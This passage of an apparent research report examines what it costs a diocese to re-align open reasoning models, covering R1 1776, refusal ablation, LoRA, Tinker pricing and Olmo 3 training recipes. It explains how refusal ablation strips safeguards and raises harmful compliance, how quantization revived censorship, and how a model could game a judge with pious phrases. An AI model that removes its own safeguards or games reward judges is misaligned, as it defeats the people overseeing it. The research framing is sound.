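| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6, 40.4, 54.5 | 50.7, 6.3, 42.1 |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5, 34.8, 41.4 | 29.5, 1.2, 30.5 |

The DeepSeek model lost only one point on GPQA after training on long reasoning examples. Huang, Hu and colleagues suggest that it lost so little because a related model had written the examples, so they resembled what the DeepSeek model would have produced itself. That seems plausible, but this training run also changed the model's behaviour less than any other run that worked at all, and the model still answered 42% of harmful requests. Researchers who report that a model kept its reasoning ability should also report how much its values changed.

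These experiments provide limited evidence about RL because all three models had learned to reason by imitating worked examples, not through RL of their own. The results show that a small set of unsuitable examples can damage reasoning, but skills that a model learned directly through RL might be either more robust or less robust.

Several groups have tried to reduce the damage. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the fall in reasoning performance, $\mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0) - \mathcal{J}_r(\theta)$, where $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are the weights before and after the new training. Its method starts with some fine-tuning on safety-related reasoning, then selects training prompts of moderate difficulty, and finishes with RL on rewards that can be checked automatically. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several methods, including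 taking examples from an existing reasoning model and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the methods it covers reduce the loss but leave a slight one.

The diocese could likewise train the model on its own reasoning. It could give the model a guide to Catholic teaching, ask it to reason through thousands of cases, keep the good results, and train on them with the guide removed. The model would then learn new conclusions in a familiar style. This depends on the model being able to produce good Catholic reasoning. Qwen3-235B still counselled believers rather poorly when given a one-page guide, so a diocese using it would have to discard many drafts or pay people to correct them.

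### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

Training can also change a model's answers without changing the reasoning that comes before them. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of R1's censorship, gives an example from QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model. When it was asked about Tiananmen Square, its reasoning covered the student protests, martial law and the crackdown of 3–4 June, then concluded that the subject was too sensitive, and the model declined to summarize it. When the researchers got R1 to reason about questions it normally censored, it similarly worked through the question in full and then gave a refusal or a stock reply in 202 of 10,030 cases.

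The way developers score answers makes such a split between reasoning and answer possible. DeepSeek scored R1's helpfulness on the final answer alone, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but scored its safety on both. If the diocese ran preference optimization only on final answers, the model could weigh the dying father's choice by secular criteria in its reasoning and then quote the Catechism in its answer. A parishioner who read the reasoning would see the mismatch. The mismatch could also matter in long tasks, where a model makes many small decisions in its reasoning that never appear in a final answer.

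R1's reasoning already reflects certain values. When DeepSeek prepared the examples for stage 3, it told its model to start by considering who the user is and what they need, including needs they haven't stated. That is sensible for customer service, but a Catholic adviser might start by asking what is right. Replacing only the answers would leave this habit of reasoning in place.

### R1 1776

Perplexity's *R1 1776* is the main case of someone changing how a very large reasoning model handles political subjects. Perplexity, an American AI search company, released it in February 2025, a month after R1 came out.

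*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Perplexity fine-tuned R1 to answer questions about topics that China censors. Human experts listed about 300 such topics. Perplexity then built a classifier to find text about them in several languages and used it to select 40,000 prompts, excluding any that contained personal information. It prepared a factual answer to each prompt, with reasoning in R1's usual style, and fine-tuned R1 on these answers. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company said that finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was one of the hardest parts. Perplexity didn't disclose where the answers came from.

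Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 prompts, with people and language models as judges. The original R1 had censored about 85% of the sensitive questions, and the judges found no censorship in R1 1776. The score on AIME 2024 fell from 80.96% to 79.8%, a difference of about a third of one problem on a 30-problem test. Scores on three other public benchmarks of knowledge, reading and mathematics changed by a few tenths of a point.

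The company ran these tests itself, and later tests by others were less favorable. *R1dacted* confirmed the main claim: R1 1776 censored none of 10,030 prompts that the original R1 had censored. But it also compared the two models' accuracy on 600 of those prompts, using answers the original gave when made to reason. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged the original more accurate 58% of the time, and OpenAI's o3 did so 62.5% of the time. In one case, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen and a co-author of the manifesto Charter 08. Language models did all of this judging, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, the comparison suggests that Perplexity's training replaced some evasions with confident mistakes, which math benchmarks wouldn't reveal.

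In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found a different problem in a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. At full precision, the model answered questions on every political topic they tried. When they rounded its weights to 8 bits each, a common way to make a model cheaper to run, it again refused to answer questions on ten groups of topics, using the original model's stock phrases. Perplexity was serving a rounded version to customers, and a company engineer confirmed that it censored more than the version the company had tested. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025.

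So the old behaviour was still in the weights, and a small disturbance was enough to bring it back. Parishes would almost certainly run a compressed copy of the model, so the diocese would need to repeat its tests on the exact file it gives them.

Microsoft retrained the same 671-billion-parameter model later in 2025 to produce *MAI-DS-R1*. It used about 350,000 examples in many languages on topics with reported biases, and another 110,000 on safety. R1 generated the reasoning and answers for both sets, according to Microsoft's catalogue entry. The company reports that MAI-DS-R1 matched R1 on general reasoning, answered about 99% of previously blocked questions, and produced less harmful content than either R1 or R1 1776. It also reports that R1 1776 had a "significant regression" on a test of mathematical reasoning in Chinese. Microsoft was promoting a competing model, but the finding fits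 the general pattern that a model can keep its headline scores while losing ability in areas its makers didn't test.

MAI DS R1 was a good model, but that didn't guarantee that anyone would run it. No provider on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to model hosts, has offered it since 12 December 2025, according to the site's *MAI DS R1* page.

R1 is now nearly two years old, and these projects provide little evidence about models that spend hours using tools. The public benchmarks that Perplexity and Microsoft describe cover factual questions, mathematics, reading and coding exercises. A retrained model could do well on all of them and still lose track of a long task. For newer models, the closest measurements from 2026 are mostly of refusal ablation, a cheaper and cruder change.

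### What refusal ablation does

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A "direction" is a pattern across those numbers that can be strong or weak at any moment. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that one direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Refusal ablation weakens this direction. In the paper's experiments, removing it made models stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

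A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals over safety, lack of ability and unclear requests. Each had its own direction, and several components of refusal remained after ablation. The paper found that the kinds share a core, and that the parts specific to each kind mainly affect how the model words its refusal.

Ablation seems to do little damage to general ability. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) studied models for court work, where refusing to translate testimony about a violent crime is a serious fault. After ablation, scores on tests of knowledge, common sense and following instructions changed by at most one point, but the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, fell by 7.1 points. The model no longer refused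 any safe requests, but it complied with 55.5% of harmful ones, up from 14.5%. A diocese that used ablation to stop a model refusing to discuss scripture would therefore also give parishioners a model with much weaker safeguards.

Standard benchmarks can miss changes in judgment. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* compared two models of 26 and 30 billion parameters with their ablated versions on 21,600 predictions of whether a Polish share would rise or fall the following week. The original models never refused this task, so in principle ablation had no refusals to remove. Yet the ablated Gemma model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the ablated Qwen model 7.4 points more often. Both ablated models used fewer words expressing uncertainty, but stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma and clearly rose in Qwen. Qwen followed the required format just as well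 after the edit, so a loss of general competence doesn't explain the shift.

Ablation's effect on political opinions depends heavily on the model. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* scored answers about Taiwan and the 1989 protests from −1 for Beijing's position to +1 for Taipei's. Ablation changed the score of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt by at most 0.06 and that of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next by 0.21 to 0.34, but the edited Qwen still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. Adding four sentences of standing instructions raised the edited Qwen's score to between +0.93 and +0.97. The difference makes sense because the instructions specified a position, while ablation only removed something from the model.

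*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) may explain why models respond so differently. Frank compared the direction associated with politically sensitive subjects to the direction associated with safety refusals. In models from three developers, the two were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.05 (1 means identical). In a fourth developer's model, they were nearly the same in the early layers, at 0.93. Weakening refusals would presumably affect political answers much more in a model like that.

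Frank also tried removing the political direction from four models with under 10 billion parameters. Three of them then gave mostly accurate answers. The fourth made up historical events in 72% of its answers, apparently because its factual knowledge was entangled with the censorship. These proportions may not hold for large models.

Refusal ablation may also become less useful as developers change their methods, because it has nothing to remove when a model no longer refuses. Across three generations of one model family that Frank tested, refusals on political questions fell from 25% to zero, while the answers became more slanted.

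Even where refusals remain, removing them doesn't add the Catholic teaching that the model lacked in the deathbed case. At most, ablation could remove an unwanted refusal before the main training starts.

### Does RL make values harder to change?

There is a reasonable argument that reinforcement learning (RL) makes a model's values harder to change without damaging its reasoning. RL teaches a model how to work through problems, and if the developer's values shape that process, an outsider who trains the model only on answers will leave those values in place. Most outsiders also can't afford to run the RL again if they damage the model's reasoning. As developers put more of their training into long tasks with tools, outsiders will risk damaging more of the model's abilities and will have fewer suitable training examples for preserving them.

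RL doesn't seem to undo a model's political training. DeepSeek-V3 censored about 73% of its answers to Perplexity's prompts and R1 about 85%, although R1 had gone through far more RL on mathematics and code.

The opposing argument is that RL on checkable problems has little to do with values, so what a model says about politics or morals remains a thin layer that someone can replace. R1's censorship was thin in several ways. In nearly all the censored cases that *R1dacted* collected, R1 skipped its reasoning and gave a stock answer. When the researchers got it to reason first, it answered about 98% of the same questions. They had selected questions that R1 censored in English, but it censored only 61% of them in Farsi. It showed no censorship when they asked it to summarize or translate articles on the same subjects.

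Rager and colleagues likewise found empty reasoning in 96% of the refusals they examined in the 70-billion-parameter R1. The missing reasoning was probably more a symptom of the refusals than a cause, because the model refused only three of 100 harmless questions when they made it skip its reasoning.

A few examples can be enough to make a reasoning model censor a topic. *R1dacted* trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 worked reasoning problems and up to 30 censored answers about Taiwan. With 30, the model gave censored answers to 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan, and it scored about the same in mathematics and science as when it was trained without them. The censorship also spread to other Chinese political topics, and the model more often skipped its reasoning on unrelated science questions.

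This looks like the opposite of the *Safety Tax* result, where 1,000 examples did severe damage. One likely reason is that the Qwen model was trained on the censored answers mixed with reasoning problems, while the *Safety Tax* models were trained on refusals alone, after their reasoning training had ended. DeepSeek also mixed general examples with reasoning problems in stage 3. The diocese should probably include plenty of mathematics, coding and tool use alongside its moral cases, even though it doesn't want to change how the model does any of them. Nobody has directly compared mixed and unmixed training at R1's size.

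Present evidence favours the argument that values stay shallow, at least for narrow behaviour. R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1, which each have 671 billion parameters, support it. The evidence that a few dozen examples are enough comes only from a 7-billion-parameter model, and the worst losses of reasoning occurred in 32-billion-parameter models.

But the set responses R1 had learned for 300 forbidden topics were unusually easy to replace, because the topics were recognizable and Perplexity could write a factual answer for each one. A moral outlook has to affect cases that nobody listed, such as a budget that includes payments to a medium. The closest attempt to train such an outlook into a reasoning model is Hwang's RL training of Qwen3.5-27B, which produced small and uneven gains. It is still unclear whether fine-tuning can give a frontier-size reasoning model a religious outlook that holds up through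 long reasoning.

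## What does it cost to re-align a frontier-size open model?

At November 2026 prices, a diocese could fine-tune a model with 2.8 trillion parameters on 40,000 examples for about $3,200. A modest RL run on the same model would cost about $91,000. Neither figure covers writing the examples or checking whether the model has become a good Catholic adviser, and for a fine-tuning run that work would probably cost several times as much as the training. Finding enough memory to hold the model is much harder than paying for the computation.

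Kimi K3 is a good worked example. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released its weights in July 2026 and called it the first open model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Nearly every layer contains 896 small networks called experts, and each token passes through only 16 of them. A computer running K3 therefore has to store all 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 4% of them for each token.

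### Holding the model in memory

At 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, K3 would need 5.6 terabytes (TB) of memory. Moonshot AI released the weights in a 4-bit format, which needs 1.4 TB. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 TB of GPU memory, which is too little even for the 4-bit weights. A server with eight of the newer B300 chips has about 2.3 TB, and the model card lists a Dell server of this kind as compatible. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more chips for running K3 efficiently, but a small group of users could manage with fewer.

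Training every parameter takes far more memory than running the model. In a common setup, each parameter needs 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which training should move it), 8 for two running averages kept by the training algorithm, and 4 for a more precise copy of the weight. The table compares K3 with a 27-billion-parameter model and leaves out the working memory for the text being processed.

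| Memory needed for | Kimi K3 | 27-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 4 bits | 1.4 TB | 0.014 TB |
| Weights at 16 bits | 5.6 TB | 0.054 TB |
| Training every parameter | 45 TB | 0.43 TB |

Full fine-tuning of K3 would therefore take about 20 of the B300 servers, or 160 chips, which the diocese would have to connect with fast networking and keep running without faults.

### Low-rank adaptation

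Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this. It leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small correction to them. Hwang's 319-megabyte adapters are corrections of this kind. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The number $r$, called the rank, is small. Training adjusts only the $r(d+k)$ numbers in $B$ and $A$, instead of the $dk$ numbers in $W$. A matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 has about 67 million numbers. At rank 16, LoRA trains 262,144 of its own, or about 0.4% as many.

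Based on K3's published dimensions, giving every expert a rank-2 correction would mean training roughly 3.3 billion parameters. These would take up about 53 GB during training, and the finished adapter file would be under 7 GB. The frozen weights also have to be in memory, which brings the total to a little over 1.4 TB plus working space. That could fit on one B300 server if the training software can use the 4-bit weights directly. If it needs a 16-bit copy, the job takes at least three servers.

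Another reason to keep the adapter separate is that merging it into K3's weights would mean rounding the result back to 4 bits. Rounding brought back the censorship that Perplexity had trained out of R1 1776.

### Does LoRA work as well as full fine-tuning?

LoRA probably matches full fine-tuning for jobs of the size a diocese would run. The main evidence is *LoRA Without Regret*, in which the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab compared the two methods on Llama and Qwen models, using ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate (the size of each training step) in every condition. On small and medium-sized sets of instruction and reasoning examples, LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning and ended at the same level. It fell behind when the dataset held more information than the adapter could store, and it did worse when applied only to the attention layers, which hold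 a minority of the parameters.

Even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning in RL on math problems. Thinking Machines had expected this because each attempt ends in a single score, which provides only about one bit of information. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provides about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama has 3 million parameters.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* suggests, as a rough rule for fine-tuning on examples, that the adapter should have at least as many parameters as there are tokens in the answers. By that rule, the K3 adapter described above has 33 times the parameters needed for 100 million tokens. A rank-32 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama has fewer than 90 million parameters, slightly too few, so the diocese would have to raise the rank.

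These results come from a company that sells LoRA training, and its experiments measured prediction error and mathematics scores, not values. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) compared more than 12 methods for RL on problems with checkable answers and found that some variants of LoRA consistently beat the standard form. It also found that an adapter can be too small, which is in some tension with the rank-1 result. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that LoRA adds strong new directions to the weight matrices that full fine-tuning doesn't, and that these directions cause the model to forget some of what it knew. LoRA still forgot less overall after one round of training, but the forgetting can build up over several rounds. If the diocese wants to revise its model every year, it would do better to train a new adapter on the original weights than to keep training the old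 one.

### The arithmetic

The usual estimate for the number of operations in a training run is

$$C = 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much again.

Suppose the diocese has 40,000 examples, the number of prompts Perplexity used for R1 1776, and each is 2,500 tokens long including the reasoning. Training K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, on these 100 million tokens would take about $6 \times 10^{19}$ operations. A chip that does $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, about 40% of the rated speed of Nvidia's older H100, would finish in 43 hours.

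LoRA cuts the 43 hours to about 29. Training a weight matrix involves three multiplications of equal size, and LoRA replaces the one that calculates the gradient for $W$ with a much smaller one. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results with free software, also puts the saving at about a third. Assuming a chip rents for $5 an hour, the arithmetic costs about $150 with LoRA and $220 without it.

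An RL run takes much more compute than the fine-tuning run because the model generates its own training text. With 10,000 prompts, 16 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt, that text comes to 1.6 billion tokens. Each token takes about 2 operations per active parameter to generate and 6 to train on, so the total is about $1.3 \times 10^{21}$ operations. That is 21 times as many as the fine-tuning run, or about 920 chip-hours.

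The real figure would be higher. A model generates one token at a time, so chips spend much of the time fetching weights from memory, and some sit idle while the longest attempts finish. If generation ran at a tenth of the assumed speed, the run would take about 3,000 chip-hours and cost $15,000.

Developers do far more RL than this. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, notes that Thinking Machines collected more than 30 million attempts when it trained its Inkling model. The diocese's 160,000 attempts would be about 0.5% of that. The diocese could hope to adjust what the developer's RL had produced, but it couldn't afford to repeat that training.

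### What a managed service charges

Until recently, the computation was the easy part of post-training. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes how it also required hiring an infrastructure team, finding GPUs, setting up software and debugging failed runs. The company's Tinker service now does most of that work. Customers write a training program on their own computer and send instructions to Tinker, which runs them on its GPUs and charges by the token. The service supports only LoRA fine-tuning.

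For Kimi K3.1 Pro, a later model of the same size as K3, Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* listed rates in mid-November 2026 of $6 per million tokens for reading prompts, $25 for writing text and $32 for training. The table applies the writing and training rates to the two runs described above.

| Model | Total and active parameters | Fine-tuning, 100 million tokens | RL, 1.6 billion tokens |
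|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion | $3,200 | $91,200 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion, 40 billion | $1,460 | $42,800 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion, 17 billion | $150 | $4,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion, 16 billion | $500 | $13,700 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion, 3 billion | $120 | $4,000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion, 27 billion | $410 | $15,500 |

The RL figures exclude the cost of processing the prompts and scoring the attempts. If Kimi K3.1 Pro also served as the judge and processed every attempt in full, that would add about $9,600. Most projects also need several runs before one works.

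Tinker's price for fine-tuning Kimi is more than 20 times the estimated cost of the arithmetic with LoRA. This is partly because Tinker offers Kimi only in a version for very long texts, and for several other models such versions cost about twice as much to train as the standard ones. The rest of the gap presumably covers memory, spare capacity, engineering and profit. In *Tinker Model Pricing*, a post for a company that rents out computing, Huynh (2026) calculates that Tinker is cheap for large mixture-of-experts models but costs two to four times as much as raw GPU time for small ones.

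Total parameter count is a poor guide to these prices. Inkling 2 Small has more than 20 times as many parameters as Qwen3.8-27B, yet it costs less to train because only 17 billion are active. Thinking Machines Lab announced the model on 5 November with closed weights and planned to release them the following week. Customers could not download their own trained versions until then (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026).

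For comparison, OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* lists training for o4-mini, a closed model, at $100 per hour.

Tinker began in 2025 with 14 Qwen and Llama models, and Thinking Machines Lab announced the service's first trillion-parameter model, Kimi K2 Thinking, that December. Six months later, the company withdrew that model, along with every Llama model and Qwen3-235B. It also withdrew the base checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3.1, leaving only base models with 9 and 35 billion parameters. A diocese that wanted to train a large base model on documents would have to arrange its own servers.

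### The service's rules

A diocese using Tinker would again depend on a company's permission, though only during training. Under Thinking Machines Lab's *SERVICE TERMS OF USE* (2026), the company can monitor what customers upload, remove any model and suspend access without notice. It forbids uses that promote hatred and anything "harmful or objectionable (in our sole discretion)". A reviewer might not object to a dataset that teaches Catholic doctrine on marriage, but if one did, the diocese would have no real grounds for appeal. The terms also list OpenAI's moderation service as a subcontractor, so another developer's classifier may screen some of the diocese's data.

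A less obvious rule that could cause more trouble bars customers from uploading health information or other data that the law treats as sensitive, which under European privacy law includes data about religious belief. The diocese couldn't train on real conversations between priests and parishioners, even with their consent, unless it first removed everything that identified them. It would probably have to train on invented conversations instead.

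On the other hand, the company promises not to train on customers' data, and it lets them download adapters for most of the open models it hosts. Once the diocese has its adapter and a copy of the original weights, the company can't take the result away. Thinking Machines' own open models carry a separate licence, the *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which bans removing safeguards to produce prohibited content but doesn't ban changing a model's religious or political outlook.

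### Examples and tests

People's time would probably be the largest cost, as these assumed figures illustrate. The diocese has Kimi K3.1 Pro draft each of its 40,000 examples four times and keeps the best draft, which costs $10,000 at Tinker's rate. A theologian paid $40 an hour then takes five minutes to check a draft. Checking one in ten of the kept drafts takes about 330 hours and costs $13,000, while checking all of them costs $133,000. To test the finished model, two reviewers spend ten minutes each on 500 new cases, which costs nearly $7,000 every time the diocese changes something.

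Even with light checking, the diocese would spend about $30,000 on examples and one round of tests, compared with $3,200 for the training run. It could save money by using fewer examples, but it shouldn't cut the tests. Without them, it might only learn from parishioners that the model gives secular advice as soon as someone pushes back.

### Skills and coding agents

A competent programmer who has never trained a model can do supervised fine-tuning through a managed service. This involves putting examples into the format the model expects, choosing a few settings, and comparing the model before and after. Beginners still make serious mistakes. For example, LoRA needs about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, and Thinking Machines finds that people often keep the lower rate and conclude that LoRA doesn't work.

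Moonshot warns that the output of K3, its large reasoning model, can become highly unstable if software doesn't pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it during a conversation. A training example in which a grieving son argues with the model's first answer should therefore include the reasoning behind that answer.

RL takes more experience. The diocese would have to write the scoring rules for a judge model, make sure attempts at the same question earn different scores, and notice when the model has learned to get high scores from the judge just by using pious phrases. Tinker supplies the computers but leaves the scoring to the customer. The diocese might not discover a fault in the rules until it has spent tens of thousands of dollars.

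AI coding agents are taking over much of the technical work. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* describes how the model wrote, ran and evaluated a job to fine-tune itself in about 27 minutes. 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026) reports that the model's successor, Inkling 2 Small, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in 4 hours and 17 minutes for $426. It wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training methods and fixed its own errors, reducing the Qwen model's prediction error on new data by about 15%.

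Open-weight agents are nearly as good as closed ones at post-training other models. In July 2026, Moonshot reported that its open-weight Kimi K3 scored 36.6 on PostTrainBench, which tests this skill, compared with 41.4 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 34.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

But these successes had clear measures of progress. Inkling's task was to answer without using the letter "e", which one line of code could check. An agent can prepare the diocese's files, choose a sensible learning rate and restart a failed run, but it can't decide what a priest should tell a family at a deathbed. If it also writes the tests, the diocese may get a model that fits the agent's idea of Catholicism. So agents mostly make SFT easier. For RL, they help with the programming, but the diocese still has the harder job of defining a good answer.

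### Choosing a model of about 30 billion parameters

A 27-billion-parameter model such as Qwen3.8-27B needs about a hundredth of K3's memory, so it fits on a single data-centre GPU at 16 bits or a good consumer graphics card at 4 bits. It saves less on arithmetic, because all 27 billion parameters are active. The fine-tuning run would take 11 chip-hours without LoRA, about a quarter of K3's 43. On Tinker, Qwen3.8-27B costs about an eighth as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Examples and tests cost almost the same for either size, because a theologian takes just as long to check a small model's answer.

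The cost difference is greatest after training, when the diocese has to keep the model running. At the assumed $5 per chip-hour, one B300 server for a K3-size model costs about $350,000 a year, while one GPU for the smaller model costs about $44,000. The diocese could instead pay by the token. At Tinker's rate for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a 2,500-token answer costs about 6 cents, so 100,000 answers a year would cost about $6,000. But Tinker's inference service for finished products is still in beta and covers only the company's own Inkling models.

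LoRA also lets organizations share the cost. One server can hold a single copy of the original weights and many adapters, and apply the right adapter to each request. Twenty organizations, such as dioceses, synagogues and secular charities, could split a $350,000 server and pay $17,500 each, and each would still have a model with its own values. A single parish would probably still choose the smaller model.

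## Do open training recipes and tools put re-alignment within a community's reach?

Open recipes and tools put the technical side of re-alignment within reach of a diocese that can hire a good programmer. Anyone can download a complete method for turning a base checkpoint into a reasoning assistant, including the training examples, code and tests. But developers mostly designed these recipes to improve mathematics, coding and instruction-following, so the diocese would have to supply the moral content itself, which few groups have done.

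### What "fully open" adds to open weights

The most complete recipe comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit. Ai2 argues that open weights alone aren't enough, and calls a model "fully open" only if its training data and code are public too. For its Olmo 3 family, Ai2 also released checkpoints from every stage, training logs and evaluation code, as Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues describe in *Olmo 3* (2025).

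The data would help the diocese trace unwanted behaviour to its source. Ai2 describes how Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* covers a study that traced social reasoning to its sources and found that dialogue-rich writing about people had an outsized influence. If Olmo gave secular advice at the deathbed, the diocese could look for the examples that taught it to, whereas with a Qwen model it could only guess.

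Public data would also let the diocese rerun Ai2's own chat training if teaching values through documents had damaged the model's chat skills.

The diocese can choose which checkpoint to start from. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists separate downloads of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct model after pretraining, SFT, preference optimization and RL, and notes that none requires permission. The diocese could take a model that can already chat and replace only the later training stages.

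### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Olmo 3's post-training builds on Tülu 3, Ai2's 2024 recipe. Tülu 3 started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and applied SFT, then preference optimization, then RL on tasks with checkable answers. Olmo 3 keeps that order, reuses many of the same prompts and adds long reasoning. The table shows what went into Olmo 3 Think 32B, the larger reasoning model.

| Stage | Data | Time and hardware |
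|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text | 9.5 days on 512 GPUs, then 35 days on 1,024 |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens in each of two runs, with extra mathematics, code and questions | About 1.5 days on 1,024 GPUs |
| Long documents | 100 billion tokens | About 1 day on 1,024 GPUs |
| SFT | 2.25 million examples with reasoning | 36 hours for four trial runs, on 256 GPUs each |
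| Preference optimization | 200,000 pairs of answers | About 18 hours for a set of trial runs, on 64 GPUs each |
| RL | 105,000 prompts | About 5 days on 224 GPUs |

The whole training process took about 56 days, and Ai2 estimates that it cost $2.75 million. A community that downloads the base checkpoint skips the first 47 days. It also inherits whatever the base model learned, including from the instructions and written-out reasoning that Ai2 deliberately included in mid-training. Unlike most developers, Ai2 published that text, so the community can read it.

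The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data is the obvious place to substitute other values. About 72% of the examples cover mathematics, science and coding. Ordinary conversations and safety requests make up only 7.5%, or about 169,000 examples, but they probably shape most of what the model says about how to live. The diocese could rewrite some or all of them and leave the rest unchanged, which would protect the model's reasoning.

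DeepSeek-R1 wrote the existing answers to those conversations and safety requests. Ettinger and colleagues filtered out examples with too many Chinese characters or with reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. This should catch recited slogans, but it can't remove leanings the filter doesn't detect.

In the preference stage, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated each preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter one generated each rejected answer. The two answers differ mostly in competence, so this stage probably does little to change the opinions the model learned in supervised fine-tuning, unless the diocese adds pairs whose answers disagree about the moral question.

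One experiment suggests that its preferred answers wouldn't have to be excellent. When the team trained a 7-billion-parameter version to imitate the larger Qwen model's answers, its average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead used the same answers as the preferred half of each pair, the score rose to 72.9. A model can apparently learn from the contrast between two answers even when the better one isn't worth imitating. A mediocre draft of Catholic counsel might therefore still be useful when paired with a clearly secular one, although the experiment tested reasoning and general skills, not values.

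The RL stage used 750 steps, each with 128 prompts and eight attempts per prompt, for a total of 768,000 attempts. That is nearly five times as many as in the diocese's hypothetical run. Ai2 then continued for another 21 days to produce Olmo 3.1, which raised the model's score on safety tests from 68.8 to 83.6. It isn't clear why the score rose, because the RL prompts had no safety category. The diocese should test its model's values again after any long RL run, even one meant only to improve mathematics.

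Ai2 developed the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the larger one, and the diocese should do the same. It could run even cheaper trials on the five fully open base models, ranging from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, that Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced in November 2026.

### What other developers publish

Other projects share parts of their recipes.

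| Model | Pretraining data | Post-training materials |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | Published | Data and code published |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | Scripts for rebuilding the dataset | Data and code published |
| Nemotron 3 (NVIDIA) | Only what NVIDIA has the right to redistribute | Code published, with the same limit on data |
| INTELLECT-3 (Prime Intellect) | Not published, because Z.ai trained the base model | Data, code and RL tasks published |

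The right-hand column matters more for re-alignment because it covers the part a community would rerun. The projects also reuse one another's work. For example, Olmo 3's SFT data includes about 114,000 coding examples from NVIDIA and 105,000 examples from Prime Intellect, an American company that trains models openly.

### How RL can train values

No program can check moral advice, so reinforcement learning on values needs another model to do the scoring. A diocese, for example, would write down its principles, have the model it is training respond to each case several times, and have a judge model score the responses against those principles. Training would then make the higher-scoring responses more likely.

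Olmo 3's training recipe already includes most of this. About a fifth of its RL prompts are general chat, and a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters scores the answers. Its instructions mention helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, creativity and detail, but no particular moral outlook. The diocese could replace those instructions with its own principles and replace the chat prompts with parishioners' problems.

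Suppose the principles forbid the model to recommend assisted death, and require it to explain what pain relief the Church permits and to help with the family's practical situation. The model answers the dying man's child four times, and a judge scores each answer from 0 to 1, for an average of 0.45.

| Answer | Score | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests hospice care, explains pain relief and helps plan the talk with the family | 0.9 | +0.45 |
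| States the Church's ban and stops | 0.5 | +0.05 |
| Lists the legal options neutrally | 0.3 | −0.15 |
| Says the father's choice should carry great weight | 0.1 | −0.35 |

The last column is the advantage, $A$. Training makes every token of the hospice answer more likely and every token of the bottom two less likely, and it barely changes the chance of the bare statement of the ban. For each token, Olmo's method tries to increase

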